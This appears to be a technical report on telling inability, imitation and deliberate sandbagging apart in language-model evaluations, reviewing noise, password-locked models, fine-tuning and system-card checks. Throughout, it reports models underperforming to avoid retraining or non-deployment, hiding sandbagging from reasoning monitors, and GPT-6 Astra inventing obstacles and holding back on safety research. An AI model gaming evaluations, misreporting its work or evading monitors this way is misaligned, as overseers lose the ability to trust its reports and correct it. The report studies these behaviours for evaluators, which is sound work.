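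Tice and colleagues tested eight open models, from small ones such as Phi-3-mini to Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters. The tasks covered school science, general knowledge, hazardous knowledge, reading and school mathematics. In most tests a prompt told the model to answer wrongly, and two tests used models trained to hide an ability. The ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 in these underperforming conditions, and from 1.00 to 1.14 in the comparison conditions, where the prompts were ordinary or the hidden ability was unlocked.

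A high ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it does not always mean that the model has recovered knowledge. Phi-3-medium had a ratio of 10.3 on a multiple-choice science test, so its starting accuracy was at most 9.7%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly might score 5%. If noise only made it stop following the instruction and guess, its score would rise to about 25%, a ratio of 5. Evaluators should therefore report both accuracies and check whether the higher one is above the guessing rate.

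The most realistic test gave Mistral Large 30 mathematics problems. The model came across a developer's note stating that the company would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved about 20 of the problems, and its reasoning on the others included a plan to answer wrongly to stay below the threshold. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and did not mention the incentive. The lack of any mention supports the idea that noise had removed the motive for failing, but the sample is small and the method keeps the best of many runs. Even if noise had no effect, a sweep of 500 runs would produce at least two perfect scores about 9% of the time if each of the ten failed problems had a 50% chance of being solved on any run.

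Later tests found noise much less reliable. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, applied it to two models trained to copy a weaker model's answers on certain tasks. Scores with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. In some cases noise raised the score by a quarter, but it often helped the unlocked versions of the same models too. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method could not distinguish a model that was deliberately underperforming from an ordinary one that needed better elicitation.

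Niyigaba and colleagues found that the effect of noise varied widely between models told to answer wrongly. On MMLU, noise raised Qwen3-32B's average score from 27.3% to 56.5% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 47.3% to 45.9%. Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 16.5% to 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five trials, so a single trial could easily have missed the gain.

The assumption that noise should not help an ordinary model is also now doubtful. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a substantial share of random changes to the weights of large pre-trained models improve performance on some task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated this search on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It made 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 that did best on one set of problems, and tested those on another set. In 12 of the models, at least one selected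 change still helped on the new problems, and on average a fifth of the selected changes did.

If a model's score rises when noise is added to its weights, a nearby version of the model does better, but the rise doesn't show why. To test whether the rise is connected to the context, the evaluator should apply the same noisy weights to the weak and neutral versions of each item. The evaluator should choose the noise level on tuning items, then check on new items whether the weak versions gain more than the neutral ones.

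### Fine-tuning models whose hidden ability is known

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows how much of the model's ability remains hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a certain password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability a method recovers without the password.

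A password-locked model resembles the mixture of authors described at the start of this report. It has learned to imitate a strong author and a weak one, and the password is the skill cue that determines which one it imitates. Training made this cue a sharp switch, whereas ordinary text contains many weak hints about the author's skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, repeating the same few examples many times. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, because a multiple-choice answer is only one letter, so each example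 contains less information and is easier to memorise.

Fine-tuning did not recover the full hidden ability when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but stayed below their hidden level, regardless of the number of examples. This matters when a model may be more capable than the people or systems that write the demonstrations. Fine-tuning also failed to recover the full ability on code criticism, where the hidden ability came from reinforcement learning. The locked model probably could not imitate GPT-4's reference answers very well.

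An evaluator without good demonstrations may still be able to check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 graded attempts. This training recovered most of the ability on programming and code criticism. It did poorly on mathematics when the weak behaviour came from a very small model, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

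These locks may be easier to remove than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do each task well, so the good behaviour was easy to bring out. In a small artificial task, unlocking a model took two to four times as much data if it had learned the lock from the start of training rather than through fine-tuning. The researchers caution that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures, such as imitation of a weak author, than about deliberate underperformance.

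Hofstätter and colleagues built harder test cases for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides a password-locked model, they made a "circuit-broken" one, in which further training changed the internal activations as well as the answers when the password was missing. Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods on both kinds of lock, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral. These are the accuracies in per cent:

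| | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First words of the reply supplied | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training of selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

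No method was best on all four models. Full fine-tuning did well on the circuit-broken base model but badly on both password-locked models, where supplying the first few words of the reply worked far better. Fine-tuning may have used too few examples, since the questions were multiple-choice and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations for questions of that type. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that the password-locked instruct model had little ability, although putting five examples in the prompt almost tripled its score.

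Results also varied between training runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on four demonstrations after prompting it to answer wrongly, its MMLU score averaged 63.6% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Training only the selected heads raised the average to 70.3% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 points. Evaluators should therefore repeat a fine-tuning test several times, with different examples and random seeds, before concluding from a low score that it failed to find the ability.

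### Teaching a skill or revealing it

The main objection to fine-tuning is that it may have taught the model the skill being tested. Knowing the training method is not enough to rule this out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning can merely make existing behaviour more frequent, if it keeps the model close to its starting point. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between eliciting a skill and teaching it, but an evaluator can learn a good deal from simpler comparisons.

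The amount of information in the examples limits what the model can learn from them. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so the answers to four such questions carry at most 8 bits. That is far too little to convey the facts behind hundreds of unrelated questions. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% on questions about facts that the examples never mention, the model must have known most of those facts already.

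This argument is weaker for tasks that depend on a method, because a model may learn the method from one worked solution. In an extreme case reported by Taylor and colleagues, models that had never hidden any ability won almost every game of noughts and crosses after fine-tuning on a single winning game. Their opponent always responded in the same way, so the models only had to repeat the winning moves.

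A learning curve, which shows the score after different numbers of examples, gives further evidence. The figures below are invented. The control is a model of similar size and general ability that is known to lack the skill, for example because its developer left the subject out of its training data.

| Correct demonstrations | Model under test | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 68% | 33% |
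| 16 | 71% | 37% |
| 64 | 72% | 46% |
| 256 | 73% | 60% |

The tested model gains 38 points from four examples and little afterwards, which suggests that it already had the skill. The control improves slowly, as a model does when it is learning a new skill. An evaluator who saw only the last row could not tell the two apart. The comparison is fair only if the models learn equally fast in general, so the evaluator should also compare their learning curves on an unrelated task that is new to both.

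Good control models are often hard to find, but the evaluator can also train another copy of the tested model on examples with the same format and poor answers. If this copy's score also rises, part of the gain from good demonstrations comes from learning the format or from disturbing the model. Greenblatt and colleagues found a small rise of this kind on two of their four tasks, but it could explain only a little of that gain.

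Models that have not been trained to underperform may also improve after one example. Taylor and colleagues saw one such model gain 10 points on difficult science questions. A gain of that size can show that the model scored below its ability with the original prompt, but it is not evidence that the model underperformed deliberately.

When fine-tuning improves performance on tasks outside the training examples, the gain is harder to explain as new learning. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on one area of mathematics, and performance on the other areas recovered fully. Training on one MMLU subject also recovered performance on others, though by varying amounts. Programming examples even helped to unlock mathematics when the two had different passwords, although a few programs cannot teach a model much algebra.

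A lack of transfer between tasks is weaker evidence about hidden ability than transfer is. One model that Taylor and colleagues tested underperformed on a single cybersecurity task, and training it on other tasks did not help. Training it on one example of that task raised its score by about 35 points. But the password raised the score by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training must have come from something other than removing the lock.

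The most useful way to test for context-induced underperformance with fine-tuning is to run the paired contexts again after training. Suppose a model scores 65% in the neutral version and 59% in the weak one. The evaluator fine-tunes it on a few correct answers, half of them in each version, and the scores on new items become 69% and 68%. The neutral score rose by 4 points and the weak score by 9. Four points of each gain could be general improvement, while the other 5 points in the weak version suggest that training weakened the effect of the cue. If the neutral score stays the same and the weak score rises to match it, the gain is unlikely to come from the model learning something new about the task.

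The distinction between teaching a skill and revealing it matters much more when the evaluator wants to know why the first score was low than when the concern is that someone might misuse the model's weights. If four examples can produce a skill, an attacker with the weights can obtain it whether the examples teach it or reveal it.

### Choosing a method

An evaluator with fine-tuning access and good demonstrations should usually start with fine-tuning. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its own method, which unlocks models through internal edits, requires access to the weights, and that fine-tuning already brings out hidden ability in that setting. Steering is more useful for testing an explanation, such as whether an inferred level of skill lowers the score. Noise is mainly worth trying when the evaluator has no demonstrations and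 can easily run the benchmark hundreds of times.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What a gain shows | What no gain shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a strong-minus-weak vector | Reading and changing activations | Matched strong and weak texts, and a search over layers and strengths | The model can do better without new information about the task; if random directions don't help, the direction matters | Little, since the vector, layer or strength may be wrong |
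| Noise | Changing the weights, without needing to read them | About 500 benchmark runs in the original procedure | A nearby version of the model does better; the cause is unknown | Very little, since noise missed known hidden ability in several models |
| Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations | Weights or a fine-tuning service | A few expert answers for long tasks, perhaps hundreds for multiple choice, and repeated runs | The skill is present or very easy to teach; controls and transfer help to tell which | Some evidence of inability if the demonstrations are good and the method works on a similar locked model |
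| Reinforcement learning on graded attempts | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Tens of thousands of attempts and a reliable automatic grader | The model can reach the skill from its own attempts, though long training may also have taught it | Little, if the model almost never produced a correct attempt to reward |

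## Telling inability, imitation and deliberate underperformance apart

When a better prompt, a steering vector or a few training examples raise a model's score, the evaluator learns that the first score was too low, but not why. The same four demonstrations could raise a model's score from 59% to 69% whether it had been imitating a weak programmer, failing on purpose or misunderstanding the answer format.

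The cause of the underperformance affects what the evaluator should do next. If the model was imitating a weak author, removing the cue that suggests low skill fixes the test, and results from prompts without such cues are probably valid. If it was responding to a consequence of scoring well, every other test with similar consequences is in doubt, even where the prompt looks harmless. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to change each suspected cause and see whether the score changes.

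### Changing the skill cue and the stakes separately

Paired contexts change only the skill cue. Also varying what the prompt says will follow from a high score gives four versions of each item. The first has a neutral author and no stated consequence. The second suggests a weak author and also states no consequence. The third has a neutral author but says that a high score will have a bad consequence, such as the developer restricting the model. The fourth combines the weak author with the bad consequence.

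Each explanation predicts a different set of scores. The figures are invented percentages.

| Explanation | Neither change | Weak author | Costly success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a weak author | 80 | 68 | 80 | 68 |
| Response to the incentive | 80 | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| Both, acting independently | 80 | 68 | 68 | 56 |
| Inability | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

If the score falls from 80 to 68 whenever the prompt suggests a weak author, regardless of any consequences the prompt describes, imitation is the most likely of these explanations. If the score falls only when the prompt describes bad consequences for doing well, the model is responding to the incentive.

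A score that stays at 68 across all four versions could have three causes. The model may be unable to do better, it may fail on purpose in anything it recognises as a test, or all four versions may share a skill cue that the evaluator overlooked, such as clumsy instructions from the scaffold. Inability becomes more plausible if fine-tuning on good demonstrations also fails to raise the score.

The score may also fall only in the fourth version. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as

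$$I = (S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{weak}}) - (S_{\text{costly}} - S_{\text{neither}})$$

With scores of 80, 80, 80 and 66, the interaction is (66 − 80) − (80 − 80) = −14 points. These scores fit two explanations. The model may underperform only where poor work would look natural, or a weak role and a threat together may resemble the opening of a story, which the model continues.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single gap takes twice as many items. In the earlier example with 400 items, the gap between two versions had a standard error of 2.4 points. The four-version design measures the cue's effect twice, once with each statement about consequences. If the errors in these two gaps are independent, their average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, so its standard error is about 3.4 points and its 95% interval extends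 6.7 points on either side of the estimate.

### Stating a consequence without asking for failure

The design does not work if the prompt that penalizes success also tells the model to fail, as many published prompts do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, describes an early sandbagging study whose system prompt instructed the model to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might be dangerous. In another study, the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half of its answers were correct. The second prompt is closer to a test of incentives, although it supplied both the goal and the threat.

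A sandbagging test in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) mixes the two even more. The prompt warns the model that developers will delete its weights if it shows advanced knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It adds that "you can give incorrect answers" and names one of the incorrect options. A model that picks that option may simply be following the suggestion.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) considers whether obedience could explain its results and rejects that explanation based on an experiment that intervened in the models' written reasoning. Such an experiment can show that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't rule out obedience, because a model can also reason its way to obeying an instruction. Leaving the instruction out of the prompt would be a cleaner way to rule it out.

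A suitable message would state only the rule, such as "Models that score above 50% on this test will be retrained to remove the skill." A control message should be identical except that "above" becomes "below." Suppose the model scores 80% with no message and 68% with the first message. If it scores 79% with the control message, it is following the incentive. If it scores 69%, mentioning retraining lowers the score regardless of the incentive, perhaps by distracting the model.

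The model also has to believe the message. Without a check on this, an unchanged score may mean only that the model did not believe the threat. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning models on invented documents that support the claim. It gave a model a plainly harmless test, claimed that the test stood in for one of dangerous capabilities, and checked whether the model underperformed once it believed this. The system prompt also told the model to underperform covertly, so any underperformance could be due to obedience rather than belief in the penalty.

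The same experiment counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in the plain condition. This selection alone can make the model appear to underperform. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time, it will get about a fifth of the selected questions wrong on a second run, even with the same prompt. An evaluator who selects questions this way should rerun the plain condition on the selected set and use the second result as the baseline.

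### What a clear result can still hide

Suppose the score falls only when success is penalized, the reversed message has no effect, and no instruction is present. The model has then responded to the incentive, but it may have been playing a role. Its training text contains stories and research papers about AI systems that hide their abilities to avoid being changed. A prompt about retraining could make an answer from such a system the most likely continuation, and the model would then answer in character. That character would also respond to incentives, so the reversed message doesn't reveal whether the model is playing a role.

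Whether the model is role-playing or pursuing a stable aim hardly matters for the current test, because the score is too low either way, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. Role-play should depend heavily on how much the prompt resembles a story, whereas a stable aim should show up in many kinds of text. To check, the evaluator can present the same rule as a dry line in a technical manual and as a dramatic warning. If the score drops only with the dramatic warning, that suggests role-play, although the model may also have found the manual less believable or not noticed the line.

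Even in the "no consequence" versions, a model can infer a consequence that nobody stated. Questions about pathogens, for example, suggest a test of dangerous capabilities whatever the prompt says. In one experiment, researchers gave a version of OpenAI's o4-mini a sandbagging test without assigning it any goal. It underperformed in none of 600 samples at first, and in 14 of 600 after further training to improve its capabilities. In many of those 14, it reasoned about the purpose of the evaluation and how the answers would be graded. An evaluator who suspects that a model has inferred a consequence can add items of similar difficulty on a harmless subject. If performance drops only on the sensitive subject, that suggests the model inferred a consequence or was cautious about the subject.

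Convention-following can be mistaken for a response to incentives as well as for imitation. If an operator's policy says that only models below a certain skill level may handle a task, the model may interpret the policy as a request to stay below that level. To check for this, the evaluator can add a sentence to every version of the prompt asking the model to do its best work regardless of the surrounding text. If the performance drop then disappears, that suggests a misunderstanding. However, a deliberately underperforming model that obeys instructions would also improve, so this test alone can't distinguish the two.

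### What the pattern of errors adds

Two models with the same score can fail on different questions. Van der Weij and colleagues proposed looking at capability profiles, which show accuracy at each level of difficulty. Suppose a model would score 80% at full ability. A weaker author would lose most on the hard questions. A model that deliberately spoils a random 15% of its correct answers would lose most on the easy ones, where it has the most correct answers to spoil. These are invented percentages:

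| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ability | 95 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Weaker author | 90 | 68 | 46 | 68 |
| Random deliberate failure | 81 | 68 | 55 | 68 |

Unexpected failures on easy questions are evidence against inability. But imitating a weak author should produce much the same pattern of failures as real weakness, because a good imitator reproduces the weak author's difficulties. A model that underperforms deliberately could also fail the hard questions first. The pattern is therefore most useful for detecting deliberate underperformance that ignores question difficulty.

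Rewording the questions gives a different kind of evidence, because a model that lacks a fact should usually fail however the evaluator asks for it. An independent researcher wrote two versions of a set of biosecurity questions, one in formal exam language and one as a casual message with informal spelling. A system prompt told three frontier models, including GPT-5.2, to answer wrongly whenever a question looked like a developer's test. With that instruction, the models were at most half as accurate on the formal version as on the casual one. Without it, they scored similarly on both.

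The comparison helps distinguish imitation from deliberate failure because the two should produce opposite results. Informal spelling suggests a less careful writer, so a model that matches the writer's skill should do worse on the casual version, while a model that deliberately fails tests should do better on it because it looks less like a test. However, the experiment gave the model a motive to fail tests, so it shows that the comparison can detect this behavior, not how often models do it without being instructed to.

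Scores below the guessing rate seem to be the most decisive evidence of deliberate underperformance. Psychologists use such scores to detect feigned memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers will still guess some correctly, so a score well below chance means that the person knew some answers and avoided them. On a test of 500 questions with ten options each, guessing gives 10% on average with a standard error of 1.3 points, so a score of 6% is about three standard errors below chance.

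Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small models with 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. One prompt told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. Others told it to answer as a struggling undergraduate or to pick the option least likely to be correct. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the subjects:

| | Ordinary prompt | Told to underperform | Struggling student | Least likely answer |
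|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45 | 43 | 44 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40 | 26 | 39 | 21 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42 | 39 | 44 | 5 |

When the prompt asked for underperformance, accuracy did not fall below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow that request, yet both scored far below chance when told to choose the least likely answer, so they could identify many correct answers and avoid them. The struggling-student role moved each model's average by 2 points or less, which could be random variation because each model answered only about a third of the questions in that role.

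Llama complied with the request to underperform, but did so by favouring certain answer letters. It chose option E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher than with the ordinary prompt.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options of 2,000 questions so that each answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall under the ordinary prompt. The preference for E was only a tendency. The model kept the same letter on 37.3% of individual questions, below the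 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of choosing by position.

This check compares how often the model picks each letter in two conditions, so an evaluator can run it without access to the model's internals. A model that strongly prefers one letter is answering with little regard to content. A model that doesn't know the answers may do that too, so the evidence of hidden ability is still Llama's higher score under the ordinary prompt. Only one model showed the pattern clearly, and Cacioli warns that other stressful prompts might cause the same preference without sandbagging.

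Evaluators also need to check below-chance scores for missing answers, which probably explain most of the very low scores of the models that played kindergarteners. If the score is still reliably below chance when only valid answers are counted, inability is hard to defend as the explanation. But the score doesn't show why the model avoided correct answers, since Qwen and Phi did so just because the prompt told them to.

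### An exercise with known answers

In an auditing game reported in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues tested ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked to underperform on some tasks. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models.

In the first phase, the second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing the models' activations, but judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it declared fit for deployment was in fact underperforming. That model had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its answers.

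Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. An automated reviewer suggested that one harmless model, which had scored 49.9% on a difficult science test, had aimed for about half to look plausible. Another harmless model was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it appeared larger. The team expected more of it and grew suspicious when it repeated failed commands, but the cause was ordinary inability. Prompting also misled the team, because harmless models often improved as much as underperforming ones, even with apparently irrelevant prompts.

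Probes did better, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. A probe trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave high readings on one of the underperforming models across many tasks, and the readings fell when the password restored that model's performance. But probes also gave false alarms on harmless models and failed on the other underperforming model. In noughts and crosses, the readings tended to be higher when the first underperforming model played correctly than when it blundered.

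In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed the underperforming model that the team had wanted to deploy and helped clear a harmless one. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It had correctly suspected the other underperforming model in the first phase, but dropped the suspicion when training on unrelated tasks brought no improvement. It ran out of time before training that model on the task where it underperformed. Tests after the game showed that one demonstration of the right task restored the performance of both underperforming models, though it also raised the scores of some harmless ones.

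Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting to detect it. Testing a model after this training gives a better estimate of its ability, even when the cause of the earlier score is unknown. The exercise cannot give error rates for any method because it had only ten models, across a trial and the final game, and one team of detectives.

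The game also provides little evidence about motives. Taylor and colleagues call the underperforming models a proxy for sandbagging, but no one had given those models a reason to score low. A method that detects them has found a gap between performance and ability, and researchers would still need to determine whether imitation or strategy caused it.

### Losses that neither factor explains

A prompt can also lower a score without suggesting a weak author or saying that success will have bad consequences. In August 2026, researchers rewrote each of 494 requests for medical advice in two matched versions, one from a user with apparent ill intent and one from an ordinary user. In one pair, a woman asks the same medical question about her 76-year-old husband, who has begun to slur his words. In the first version, she noticed it while sorting fake receipts for charity money she had stolen. In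 the second, she was sorting pledge receipts for a charity drive.

The researchers removed refusals and replies that focused mainly on ethics. The remaining replies to users with apparent ill intent gave less detailed advice and scored lower. When the two replies contradicted each other on a fact or a recommendation, neither version was consistently more accurate. Models modified to rarely refuse showed similar results.

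The loss depended on how the test awarded points. The medical benchmark credits each relevant item in a reply, which favours long answers. When asked to review scientific literature, the models tended to cite fewer papers for the ill-intentioned users, though not consistently, and invented references about as often as for other users. There was no general drop in scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Two Llama models formatted their answers wrongly more often, but their correctly formatted answers were just as accurate. The researchers also found no difference in a small test of code for training neural networks.

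A model imitating a weak author should make more mistakes, but these replies instead contained fewer points. The closest explanation may be that the model partly refuses without saying so. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, describe the effects as small and sometimes inconsistent, and cannot rule out that other differences between the paired prompts caused them. The ill-intent prompts therefore reduced performance for reasons that are still unknown.

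OpenAI found a larger loss in its own work with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's report. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that on safety research Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. They then built matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. In most of the original safety research sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

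Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, had said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. However, he says OpenAI has no evidence that the model was acting strategically on the matched tasks, and that a simpler explanation is that it finds the work dubious but does not want to refuse openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. That fits his explanation, because a more cautious model would hold back more on work it regards as dubious, but a strategic model might respond the same way. The experiment shows that the description of the task lowered the score, but the reason is undetermined.

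### What developers' system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards at release, gives the most detailed account of sandbagging checks. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with three attempts at each, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model then checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the prompt also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor detected sandbagging on less than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions.

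OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The test measured whether Astra can do this when asked, and it does not estimate how often Astra would do it unasked. Astra did not hide its sandbagging any better when the prompt only mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning. Still, the test results limit what an evaluator can conclude from clean transcripts. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that a model's actions alone would not show conclusively whether a poor result was intentional or came from a lack of ability.

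Written reasoning may become even less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

Refusals also lower scores. The card reports that Astra scored 63.3% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra might therefore have been able to match or exceed the experts, so this test cannot show that it falls short of them. However, this adjustment does not account for wrong answers given on purpose.

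Apollo Research, an external tester that checks models for deception, found that Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK's AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research in a test that did not prompt it to do so. However, that test looked for sabotage and could easily miss a loss of effort like the one OpenAI later measured.

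For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a broader and lighter check, in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. If such a check finds no cases, the rate of sandbagging that the grader can recognise is probably below 0.3%. If the grader recognises only one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The recognition rate matters because a model can underperform without leaving anything suspicious to read, as the best imitator in the auditing game did. Developers could estimate this rate by adding transcripts from models known to be underperforming and counting how many the grader flags.

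A fall in scores from one model to the next is even harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of a later card, thezvi notes that scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly while signs of evaluation awareness rose, and worries about sandbagging. OpenAI had also changed when these models refuse high-risk requests. Greater evaluation awareness, the change in refusals or chance could each lower a score, so we can't infer intent from the decline alone.

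### Reaching a verdict

An evaluator can work through the possible causes in an order that removes the simplest ones first.

1. Separate wrong answers from refusals, missing answers, timeouts and format errors. Calculate the score with refusals counted as wrong and again with them counted as right.
2. Try to raise the score with a neutral prompt, a few good examples and, where possible, fine-tuning on correct demonstrations. Give the same help to a control model that lacks the skill.
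3. Run the four versions that vary the skill cue and the cost of success. Add the reversed consequence, an irrelevant role and a sentence asking for the model's best work.
4. Look at accuracy by difficulty, at rewordings and at how often the model chooses each option. Treat these patterns, along with written reasoning and probes, as supporting evidence.
5. Repeat the decisive comparison on new items, with enough of them to detect the gap.

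The results then support one of these verdicts:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The score is low in all four versions, and good demonstrations don't raise it although they work on a similar model with known hidden ability | Inability is likely |
| The score falls with the weak-author cue at either level of stakes, and the controls rule out extra difficulty, distraction and convention | Imitation is likely |
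| The score falls when high scores are costly but not when low scores are, with no instruction to fail | The model responds to the incentive; whether it is playing a role is undetermined |
| Demonstrations raise a score that was low in all four versions, by more than they raise the control's | The score was too low; the cause is undetermined |
| The score falls only when both changes are present, the controls disagree, or the intervals are too wide | Undetermined |

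A model may lack some of the skill and also imitate a weak author. When causes combine like this, the evaluator should report the size of each effect instead of choosing one cause.

An evaluator can properly report the cause as "undetermined", but should also give the highest score obtained by fair means and confirmed on new items, the explanations that remain, and a comparison that would distinguish between them. For the matched tasks on which Astra did worse, that comparison might use a third description, which presents the work as equally sensitive but unrelated to AI safety. If Astra also did worse under that description, caution about sensitive tasks would become the more likely explanation. If it did worse only when the work was described as safety research, both caution specific to that subject and deliberate underperformance would remain possible.
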